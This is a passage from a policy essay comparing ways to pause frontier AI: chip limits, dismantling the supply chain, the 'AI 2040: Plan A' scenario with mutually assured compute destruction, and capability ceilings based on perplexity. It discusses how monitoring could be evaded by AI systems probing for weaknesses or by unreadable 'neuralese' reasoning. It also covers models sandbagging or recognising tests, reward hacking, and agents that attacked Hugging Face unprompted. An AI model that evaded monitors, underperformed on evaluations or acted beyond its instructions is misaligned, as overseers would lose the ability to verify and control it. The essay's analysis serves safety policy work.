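Limits on training hardware also don't restrict inference scaling, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as the main source of new capability at the frontier today. The hardwired pause would make inference cheaper, so regulators would have to judge a model by what huge numbers of fast copies might do over ten years. Inference-only chips that ran only approved models would help governments control inference, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers necessary once dangerous models exist. However, the old chips could still run any model.

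Those copies could also work on better algorithms, but the pause would leave many AI researchers with few training-capable chips on which to test their ideas. Progress would stay slow if experiments are the bottleneck. Otherwise, the project with hidden chips would benefit most, because it could use the new methods at once.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, the announcement of *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, when training runs become too small to police. Hardware limits delay that point, but they can't prevent it while algorithms keep improving.

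### Dismantling the supply chain

The hardwired pause has a short breakout time. Chip factories would keep running, so a government that left the treaty could order them to return to the old designs, and new training-capable chips might appear within months. Some people who favour a long halt therefore want states to dismantle the advanced chip industry. They argue that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, so the race couldn't restart at once if the treaty collapsed.

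*AI breakout time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for this kind of design. That deal limited Iran's enrichment equipment so that the country would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. It broke down for political reasons that had little to do with its design.

The long rebuilding time is believable because the industry depends on many specialised firms that can't easily replace one another. Some chips take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A plant also needs service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with them only around 2019. China has spent years trying to build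 its own supply chain and still hasn't finished, despite having plenty of money and foreign machines to study. But a country rebuilding the industry would already know that the machines work. If the treaty collapsed early, the country could also rehire many of the engineers, so ten years seems more likely than twenty. A long rebuilding time becomes more plausible the longer the treaty lasts, because the engineers retire.

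The time gained also depends on how much of the chip industry states dismantle. Manufacturers can make Nvidia's A100, the chip OpenAI used to train GPT-4, with older lithography machines instead of EUV machines. If states scrapped only the EUV machines, a country that left the treaty could soon make chips good enough for a large training run, and better algorithms would make each of those chips more useful than it was in 2022. To gain a decade or more, states would also have to scrap many of the older machines, which make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment too.

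Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objects that a small covert project matters more when the world has little computing power. Thirty thousand hidden chips are 0.1 per cent of a stock of 30 million, so the honest states would have far more compute and could overtake a cheat once they discovered the project. The same chips are 10 per cent of a stock of 300,000. The cheat might then be ahead of everyone else, and the others would need ten years to build the chips to catch up, so the long rebuilding time that prevents a new race would also prevent them from responding.

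One answer is that 30,000 chips can train the same model no matter how many chips other countries have. If nobody can control the resulting superintelligence, a rival's larger data centres offer little protection. Cheating would also be harder in a world without a chip industry. A country that cheated couldn't buy replacements for failed chips or hide its purchases in a busy market, and it would probably have worse algorithms because fewer people could run experiments.

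This answer is convincing if the main danger is an AI that escapes everyone's control. It is much weaker if the cheater could control the AI and use it against other countries, which would have no quick way to respond. States could keep a jointly guarded reserve of chips for that emergency, but the reserve would also let them restart the race quickly, which dismantling is meant to prevent.

### What the limits would cost

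Even a call by AI executives for a voluntary slowdown drove down chipmakers' shares. Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that on 14 September Nvidia's fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent. But Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in AI companies' growth, because they could keep selling access to their current models.

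The hardwired pause would preserve that income, and chipmakers would gain orders for replacement chips. States would also have less need to switch off chips that inspectors can't check, a step Barnett treats as a last resort.

The largest direct cost would probably fall on the owners of training-capable chips. Cloud companies commonly spread the cost of a server over five or six years. If governments let them use the old chips for that long, the owners would lose little, but the stock available for cheating would remain large for half of the planned decade. A faster phase-out would be safer, but governments would probably have to compensate the owners. Customers might pay more too, because the few companies with approved models would face no new competitors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday recognise this danger and want regulation to stop those companies from exploiting their position.

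Dismantling the supply chain would be far more disruptive, because nobody could replace chips that failed. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, half of the world's AI chips would be gone in just over seven years, and the services that run on them would have to shrink or become more efficient.

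## AI 2040's Plan A: hold software back and let hardware grow, or the reverse

People who want to dismantle the chip industry believe a treaty is safer if the world has few AI chips. In the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments instead slow the search for better algorithms but let the stock of chips grow several thousandfold during the 2030s. Each superpower keeps the means to destroy the other's data centres if the agreement fails. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act and in 2040 if they follow the plan.

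The group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. Even if governments carried out the plan, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

### From the first declaration to the mid-2030s

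In the scenario, the United States shows unusually good judgment and every other country behaves as it plausibly would, which includes cheating. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances in AI, an American president proposes a joint regime to China. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because it shares the American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A tie would appeal less to China if it caught up. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought both governments still saw AI as just an important economic and military technology.

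Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments first take control of new chips, which manufacturers may sell only to licensed customers, under the supervision of inspectors from both countries. The governments also declare the chips they already have, and sales records help trace any they leave out. Meanwhile, companies temporarily stop training new models. Semafor reports that this pause is meant to give the industry time to build the structures for safe development.

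In the scenario, those structures are ready in 2030. Owners move nearly all their chips into monitored data centres ("whitesites"), and inspectors from the other side check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The target is 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of the compute. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan has no comparable figure for research hidden inside permitted traffic, although it mentions the possibility in a footnote.

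Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so monitoring that was ready in 2030 could come too late to prevent it. Governments would have to start earlier than they do in the scenario, or enforce the temporary stop with cruder tools for a year or more. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules.

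Once training resumes, companies have to publish how they train their models and what research they do on their clusters. The team calls this "total research transparency". Model weights and customers' conversations stay secret. Kokotajlo argues that publication would improve safety research, expose dangerous practices and show the public which values companies train into their models. It would also help other companies and countries catch up, which he wants so that a few executives or one president can't control all the most capable AI.

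Governments also use transparency to decide what to forbid, as *total research transparency would be nice* explains. Each country regulates its own companies but can see everyone's research, and it can ask the others to agree to ban anything it dislikes. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

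One episode in *AI 2040* shows how such a decision might go. Companies want to use continual learning, which lets a model pick up new abilities after its release. It would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine pre-release safety tests, and any covert project could use it. American regulators want a ban, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

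The plan has no voting rule or arbitrator for such disputes. Kokotajlo's team prefers to let governments settle them case by case, and a rigid procedure might suit AI badly. But under the plan, each country would leave its data centres vulnerable to the other, so both would probably want to know beforehand how they would settle a disagreement.

From the early 2030s the two governments raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, at the same time and by the same amount. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Kokotajlo's team thinks guarded data centres and constant monitoring could contain AI at that level even if it were misaligned, but could not contain a superintelligence. Billions of copies of this AI then spend several years on alignment research before humans hand some lasting authority to AI around 2040. Thomas Larsen, also on the team, told Axios' *First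 look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the change over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one.

Life under the plan would still change quickly. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Governments share out the proceeds as a citizens' dividend. This abundance is meant to help keep voters and companies loyal to the treaty.

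### Why the plan does not stop AI altogether

The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, which almost completely stops work on making frontier AI more capable for an unspecified time. AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress slows to a tenth of its former pace or less. Kokotajlo considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. In the version his team likes best, governments accept from the start that the stop will end, and use several years of it to plan how to resume.

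The team's main objection to a longer stop is that treaties end. If this one collapsed after twenty years, the race would restart, and researchers would have had no better AI to study or to help them in the meantime. Second, the team estimates that a government that hid some of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach superintelligence, so the honest parties should finish their work before then. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving until a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous model. Governments could prevent that only by slowing the whole economy or by taking measures that Alexander describes as authoritarian-seeming.

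Alexander adds that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so each year of delay prolongs those dangers while it reduces the danger from AI. The scenario's main text leaves out this consideration, which he thinks argues for a delay of decades at most.

Supporters of Plan S are more hopeful about what would happen in that time. One reader suggested that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now, and could then restart AI development slowly. As Kokotajlo's team says, the choice depends mainly on whether the treaty would last and how much more capable AI would add to safety research. A stop is better if the treaty is likely to last and more capable AI would add little, while Plan A is better if the treaty is fragile and AI at the level of human experts is both useful and containable.

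As written, Plan S also lets factories keep making more and better chips, a flaw that would be easy to correct. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a ten-year stop would end with a thousand times as much, and the race would restart far faster than before. Another reader therefore proposed that Plan S shrink the stock of chips and ban research into more efficient ones. Plan A, which lets chips accumulate by design, has the same problem on a larger scale.

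### How many chips could stay hidden

Plan A's figures for hidden compute seem to conflict. Alexander reports that inspectors should find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 per cent hidden. The AI Futures Project separately assumes a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million at that time.

The first figure is the share of chips that a search might miss, whoever owns them, and the second is the size of one country's secret programme. In the scenario, China holds about 8 per cent of the world's computing power before the deal.

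| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | 1.5 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| World, start of 2029 | 200 million | 3 million |
| China's share, start of 2029 | 16 million | 240,000 |

A project of 500,000 chips is therefore about twice as large as China could hide if inspectors found 98.5 per cent of its chips, and would use a sixth of all the chips they might miss worldwide. Assuming a project of this size is reasonably cautious as long as the missing chips belong to many different owners.

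The 98.5 per cent is harder to accept. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That median is already larger than the scenario's covert project and equals about a third of China's total computing power. Many smuggled chips probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres, where their electricity use would reveal them. But sales records would not lead inspectors to them, and the Chinese government could choose which ones to declare. Smuggled chips should matter less by 2029 if the world stock grows as the scenario assumes, since Epoch AI's figures imply it was only about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026.

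The plan's safety margin depends heavily on how many chips are hidden. In the scenario's covert-project branch, a project with 500,000 chips builds a superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the pause. One reader asked why this would take so long when companies racing openly would need about a year. Kokotajlo's team answered that in an open race, about half of the world's 200 million chips would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

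The team also estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final stretch to superintelligence about five times faster. By that rule, a project with all 3 million missing chips would work three and a half times as fast as one with 500,000, and would finish in about four years instead of 14. It would have a superintelligence in 2034, before the open projects reached their planned stopping point. One government is unlikely to gather every missing chip in the world, but the example shows how important it is to find them.

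Kokotajlo's team expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because it expects AI to have helped invent reliable lie detectors for questioning officials. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such detectors appearing under Plan A at about two in three. Without them, the team would be less confident, but it still thinks inspectors would very likely discover a project of 500,000 chips.

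### Why slow the algorithms and not the chips

Plan A lets hardware grow and holds software back because governments can shut down or destroy chips but can't recall a published algorithm. If progress comes mainly from larger data centres, the parties can undo much of it. Better algorithms would also help covert projects, but a new data centre in a monitored zone would not. As openly held computing power grows a hundredfold, a covert project that stays at 500,000 chips falls from 0.25 per cent of the world's computing power to 0.0025 per cent.

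The team also thinks it is safer to reach a given capability with larger models than with more efficient designs. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, called a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of deception. A more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", streams of internal numbers that nobody can read directly. With plenty of chips, developers can keep using models that reason in readable text. This advantage may shrink, because a larger model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

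It is less clear whether governments can slow algorithmic progress at all. Publishing a discovery should make it less profitable, since competitors can copy it at once. But researchers also like to publish, and companies that let them can recruit better ones. Most of the ideas behind modern AI, including the transformer, came from people who shared them freely. An AI 2040 co-author conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithms would depend mostly on regulation rather than transparency.

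A reader doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and imagined how it might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use, and academics notice that the model also seems cleverer. The American regulator, with 200 staff, is busy with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, several other companies have copied the method. A month later, signs emerge that the method makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade a dozen leaders to abandon it.

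Halving the speed of algorithmic progress would not slow AI much by itself. Suppose that algorithms now improve tenfold a year and the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold. Together they make training 50 times more effective each year. At half speed, algorithms would improve about 3.2-fold a year. If compute still grew fivefold, the combined gain would be 16-fold, or about 70 per cent of the original speed on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the slowdown would have to come from the common ceiling on capabilities, and companies would have the chips and many of the methods to exceed it.

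### What happens if the treaty collapses

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought sympathises with Plan A but thinks it lets the danger it is meant to control build up. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he considers what would happen if the agreement broke down and somebody started an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

Davidson takes his numbers from the scenario's own supplements. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold) from 2030 to the start of 2033, which makes a hundredfold in three years. It grows at that rate for one more year and then by about 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.6-fold, a year until 2040, which makes roughly another hundredfold. If each tenfold rise makes the explosion five times faster, compute that has grown by a factor *G* makes it faster by

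5^(log₁₀ G).

For a hundredfold rise this is 5², or 25, and for a ten-thousandfold rise it is 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column uses a weaker effect of 2.5-fold, the figure for experimental compute alone in the team's forecasting model.

| Year of collapse | Growth in compute since 2030 | Length at 5-fold per tenfold rise | Length at 2.5-fold per tenfold rise |
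|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 58 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 9 days |

The larger effect is probably closer to what the team has in mind, because in an explosion extra chips would run more AI researchers and train bigger models as well as allow more experiments. But an explosion measured in hours is hard to believe, because some steps take a fixed time, such as waiting for one experiment's result before designing the next. If more chips couldn't shorten 5 per cent of the year's work, the explosion would take 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. That would still be far too fast for a government to make new policy, but inspectors might have time to notice it.

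The 2040 figure also assumes an enormous amount of construction, since ten thousand times 200 million H100-equivalents is 2 trillion. Even if chips used a hundred times less power for the same work, running that many would take several times the electricity the world now generates. In the scenario, robots build the power plants and factories, and one reader with experience of industrial sites thought this would take much longer than the team expects. Slower construction would leave less compute for an explosion, but it would also delay the abundance Plan A promises. Kokotajlo describes a milder danger than Davidson does. He expects the world to have one or two orders of magnitude more compute at the time of a collapse, a level that Davidson's figures place within the first three years.

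Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their discoveries and governments then forbid the dangerous ones, so anyone who broke the treaty could immediately use powerful methods from a public list. Because Plan A helps companies and countries catch up, more of them would also be able to start an intelligence explosion. If each feared that another might do it first, the pause would become less stable.

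How much a faster race later would matter depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an uncontrolled race is almost certain to end in disaster, making a later race a hundred times faster adds little to the danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A could cause the event it is meant to prevent. However, after studying expert-level AI for several years, people would start the explosion knowing much more about alignment than they would in 2030, and that knowledge could help more than a slower pace would.

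Davidson also worries that Plan A would shift the balance of power towards China, which has far less compute than the United States today. The plan would raise China's share from 8 per cent to about 20 and publish the algorithms that gave American companies their lead. If the treaty then failed, China would have a much better chance of winning the AI race. He fears that this could end in a global dictatorship, although he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

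### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A deals with the build-up of chips by ensuring that they are destroyed if the treaty collapses. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of the Chinese army, and China builds its own in Canada, within reach of the US army. The chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival power. If either country breaks the agreement, the other stops the messages and destroys the violator's data centres, then loses its own. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles "mutually assured AI malfunction", a 2025 idea in which states deter one another from seizing a lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

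Each country also keeps some chips at home, in what the plan calls cold storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. After mutual destruction, the world would therefore return roughly to the 2030 balance, except for what people had learned.

Mongolia's electricity grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts, roughly what two of today's largest training runs need. When a reader pointed this out, Kokotajlo replied that AI will need new power plants anyway, and that the Americans might as well build theirs in Mongolia.

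Davidson's first doubt is whether inspectors could detect a violation quickly enough. A cheat might tamper with the monitoring equipment or send information through unmonitored channels, and could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work. If detection took three days, a two-week intelligence explosion would be about a fifth of the way through, and a 14-hour one would already be over. The cheat could also use the delay to copy its new models and methods to a safe place, and would then start the next race ahead.

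Destroying the data centres might also take too long. A government planning to break the treaty would prepare for the response, for example by disabling the shutdown mechanism in its chips or having troops ready to defend the sites. Davidson would therefore keep each country's forces well away from its own data centres. The arrangement becomes harder to manage when a third power catches up. If Europe built some of its data centres near China and some near the United States, neither China nor the United States could destroy all of them alone, and the United States would have to trust China to do its part.

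His greatest doubt is whether the cheated country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that if it fires first, the other will fire back. Similarly, China would be reluctant to destroy American data centres because it would then lose its own. If the United States cheated, China could either let the race continue with both sides' data centres intact, or destroy them all and accept a certain and immediate economic disaster.

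Destroying the active chips would also worsen China's position relative to the United States. Davidson cites the plan's figures for 2040, when China has 20 per cent of the world's active computing power and the United States has 35 per cent. If only the chips in cold storage survived, China would have 8 per cent and the United States 80 per cent. China would fall from more than half of American capacity to a tenth of it. An American government might even be tempted to trigger the destruction to gain this advantage, and China would have to consider that before signing.

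Because robots could soon rebuild destroyed data centres, the plan also confines chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can destroy. By the late 2030s those zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get export controls on its chips lifted, and expects far greater resistance to bombing most of a country's industry. The threat would also become less credible as Plan A succeeded, since each year of rapid growth would increase the economic damage from carrying it out, while the original fear of AI receded.

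This last objection is the hardest to answer, because better technology doesn't remove it. The threat is credible only if both governments still believe that a fast intelligence explosion would probably kill their own people too. Leaders who believe this would have less reason to cheat, so the threat is most needed when leaders stop believing it, which is also when they are least likely to carry it out.

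Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide to attack as soon as they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic. If the system had a one-in-10,000 chance each week of mistaking innocent activity for a violation, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be about 5 per cent. An intelligence explosion would also be harder to detect than a missile launch, which is visible to satellites and radar. It might look like ordinary computing, and inspectors might argue for days before they recognised it.

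### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson proposes instead to ban building new AI chips and chip factories, and to let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. If the treaty collapsed, there would be no vast stock of new chips to speed up the race, so governments would have less need to threaten each other's economies.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone helped to produce the scenario, proposes something similar called "Plan A*". Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but not try to stop algorithmic research, which would slow down anyway for lack of chips. In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement, he estimated that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Davidson wants to control how fast software advances. Habryka's version relies on the scarcity of chips instead, so governments would not have to decide which ideas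 to forbid.

Habryka's estimate is plausible if research depends on compute. Under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, with the rough value of β worked out earlier, algorithms would become about 330 times more efficient in 15 years of frozen compute and about 1,900 times more efficient in 30. The freeze would last as long as he hopes if superintelligence needed between 330 and 1,900 times as much compute as the existing chips could supply at the start of the freeze. It would fail much sooner if AI systems could find better algorithms with few experiments.

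The starting date matters just as much. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a compute freeze that began in 2027 delayed superintelligence long enough to fit Habryka's range, but one that began in 2029 delayed it far less. Governments that waited until 2030, as they do in Plan A, could not count on 15 years.

**Leakage** of algorithmic improvements is the main weakness of both alternatives. If algorithms improved twofold a year for ten years and every improvement leaked, a covert project with 500,000 chips could train what would take about 500 million chips today. In the scenario, that is more than twice the world's stock at the start of 2029. A covert project would gain less under Plan A, because more of the progress would come from chips it doesn't have.

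Davidson would reduce the leaks by improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or only on special hardware that covert projects lack. But security conflicts with publishing everything, so the public would see much less of how companies train AI. If American and Chinese inspectors could still see each other's research, both governments would also learn any algorithm that made superintelligence possible on a few chips. Each could then run it secretly, so the treaty would depend on both being too afraid to do so.

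Plan A also looks better for alignment, at least at first. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have to make models more capable through better designs, and the most advanced might reason in neuralese, which people can't read. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to align such systems, unless somebody can enforce a permanent ban on them. Under Plan A, highly capable AI with readable reasoning would do that work before anyone built the unreadable kind. Under his alternative, researchers would start earlier and with less capable help, but they could stop more safely if something went wrong.

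Davidson is unsure which route is safer overall, but he would begin with software, mainly because it would be easier to change course later. If governments then found that they couldn't align neuralese, they could build more data centres and switch to hardware, though it would take a while. If they started with hardware and found that they couldn't detect cheating or destroy data centres quickly enough, they would have to scrap an immensely valuable industry, and few would agree to do so.

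The argument is strong for chips, because governments rarely destroy valuable things that are working well. Its weakness is that a country can in principle dismantle its data centres but can't take back ten years of better algorithms, which would help every hidden chip. Starting with software preserves the option of building more hardware later, but it permanently reduces the number of chips a cheat would need. Governments could keep both options open only by holding back both chips and algorithms for the first few years, while they found out how well inspection works. That would be much closer to the opening years of Plan S than to either Plan A or Davidson's alternative.

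## Ceilings set by measured capability instead of training compute

Plan A's common ceiling limits what AI models can do, and in autumn 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed similar limits. A cap on training compute blocks a capability only until better algorithms make it achievable with less compute than the cap allows. If the rule forbids the capability itself, a developer whose methods become ten times more efficient reaches the ceiling with less compute but still has to stop there, so the rate of algorithmic progress, *g*, no longer affects how capable its models are allowed to be.

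Algorithmic progress can still help uninspected developers reach a capability ceiling. A thousand hidden H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If the ceiling is set at a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, their owner needs algorithms 40 times more efficient to reach it. That takes 3.4 years if efficiency triples every year and 1.6 years if it grows tenfold, plus the year of training. Developers who comply with the treaty may speed this up, because they can keep reducing the compute needed to train permitted models and publishing their methods. A capability ceiling therefore requires the same search for hidden chips as a compute cap.

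The other gap is that tests may underestimate a model's abilities. A developer may train the model to do badly, the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, or users may later find a way of prompting it that no tester tried. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the developer's research for signs of it. But The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current auditing methods to become less effective and models to get better at recognising evaluations.

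A capability ceiling is also harder to enforce in time. Inspectors can count chips before a training run begins, but they can test a model only once it exists, and nobody can prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy of a forbidden model. A workable ceiling would therefore require testing models at intervals during training and leaving a margin for any capabilities that post-training adds.

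### Amodei's thresholds

In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw little sense in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

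The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

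On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. Three concern risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. A fourth is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The fifth is the capability ceiling. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to limits on compute. He suggests no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would choose.

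It is therefore impossible to say how strict the ceiling would be or whether any existing model would exceed it. Enforcement is doubtful too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports the principles but sees no way to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. It adds that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

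### Perplexity, with an example

OpenAI has suggested a number to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and other post-training. The model reads a passage it has not trained on and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

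log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose a passage has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) / 4, or 0.80. The perplexity is *e* to that power, about 2.2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the second probability from 0.25 to 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-perplexity falls to 0.69.

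On OpenAI's scale, that small step represents a large change in capability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

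A limit based on perplexity has two advantages over one based on FLOP count. Perplexity reflects better pretraining algorithms as well as bigger runs, and developers can forecast it before a run and watch it fall during one, so they could stop before crossing the limit.

Eight days after Pachocki's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity and other tests would define the limits. The main condition for the first would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot,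 according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

Pachocki acknowledges the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. An unknown share of any text is unpredictable, which sets a floor on the score. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so moving the limit in equal steps would permit increasingly large gains.

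Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, each with a total of 200 before the division by *n*. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.8, while one that splits it into 200 scores 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but one company's model might still score better because it trained on more text resembling the test.

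### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's:

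| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, the capability scores of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in perplexity.

A perplexity limit would therefore also become less effective over time, because of improvements in post-training instead of pretraining. The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in perplexity, while GPT-4.5's better pretraining added only 10 points. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same perplexity as GPT-4 did nearly three years earlier, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have prevented little of OpenAI's progress in between. Such a limit would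 restrict more today, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies would game the measure. A ceiling would give them a reason to make their models look worse, rather than better as with ordinary benchmarks. A company could, for instance, leave text resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the same material afterwards, when nobody was measuring perplexity. Keeping the test passage secret would make this harder, but developers could still move other kinds of learning to the later stage.

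He also worries that a limit on pretraining would make reinforcement learning the main legal way to improve a model. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic's automated tests are consistent with this worry, as their misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But, as Kaplan recognises, models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

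OpenAI reasonably answers that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Kaplan accepts, and that this makes them harder to monitor. A limit on pretraining might therefore produce models that are easier to monitor but more likely to cheat. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, resident auditors, and a delay before companies use new models to develop the next ones. This would be harder to game than a single score. But negotiators would have more to settle, since two governments would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

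He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A compute cap at that level, a fifth of what the largest runs of 2025 used, would have allowed most of them.

### How much time a delay gains

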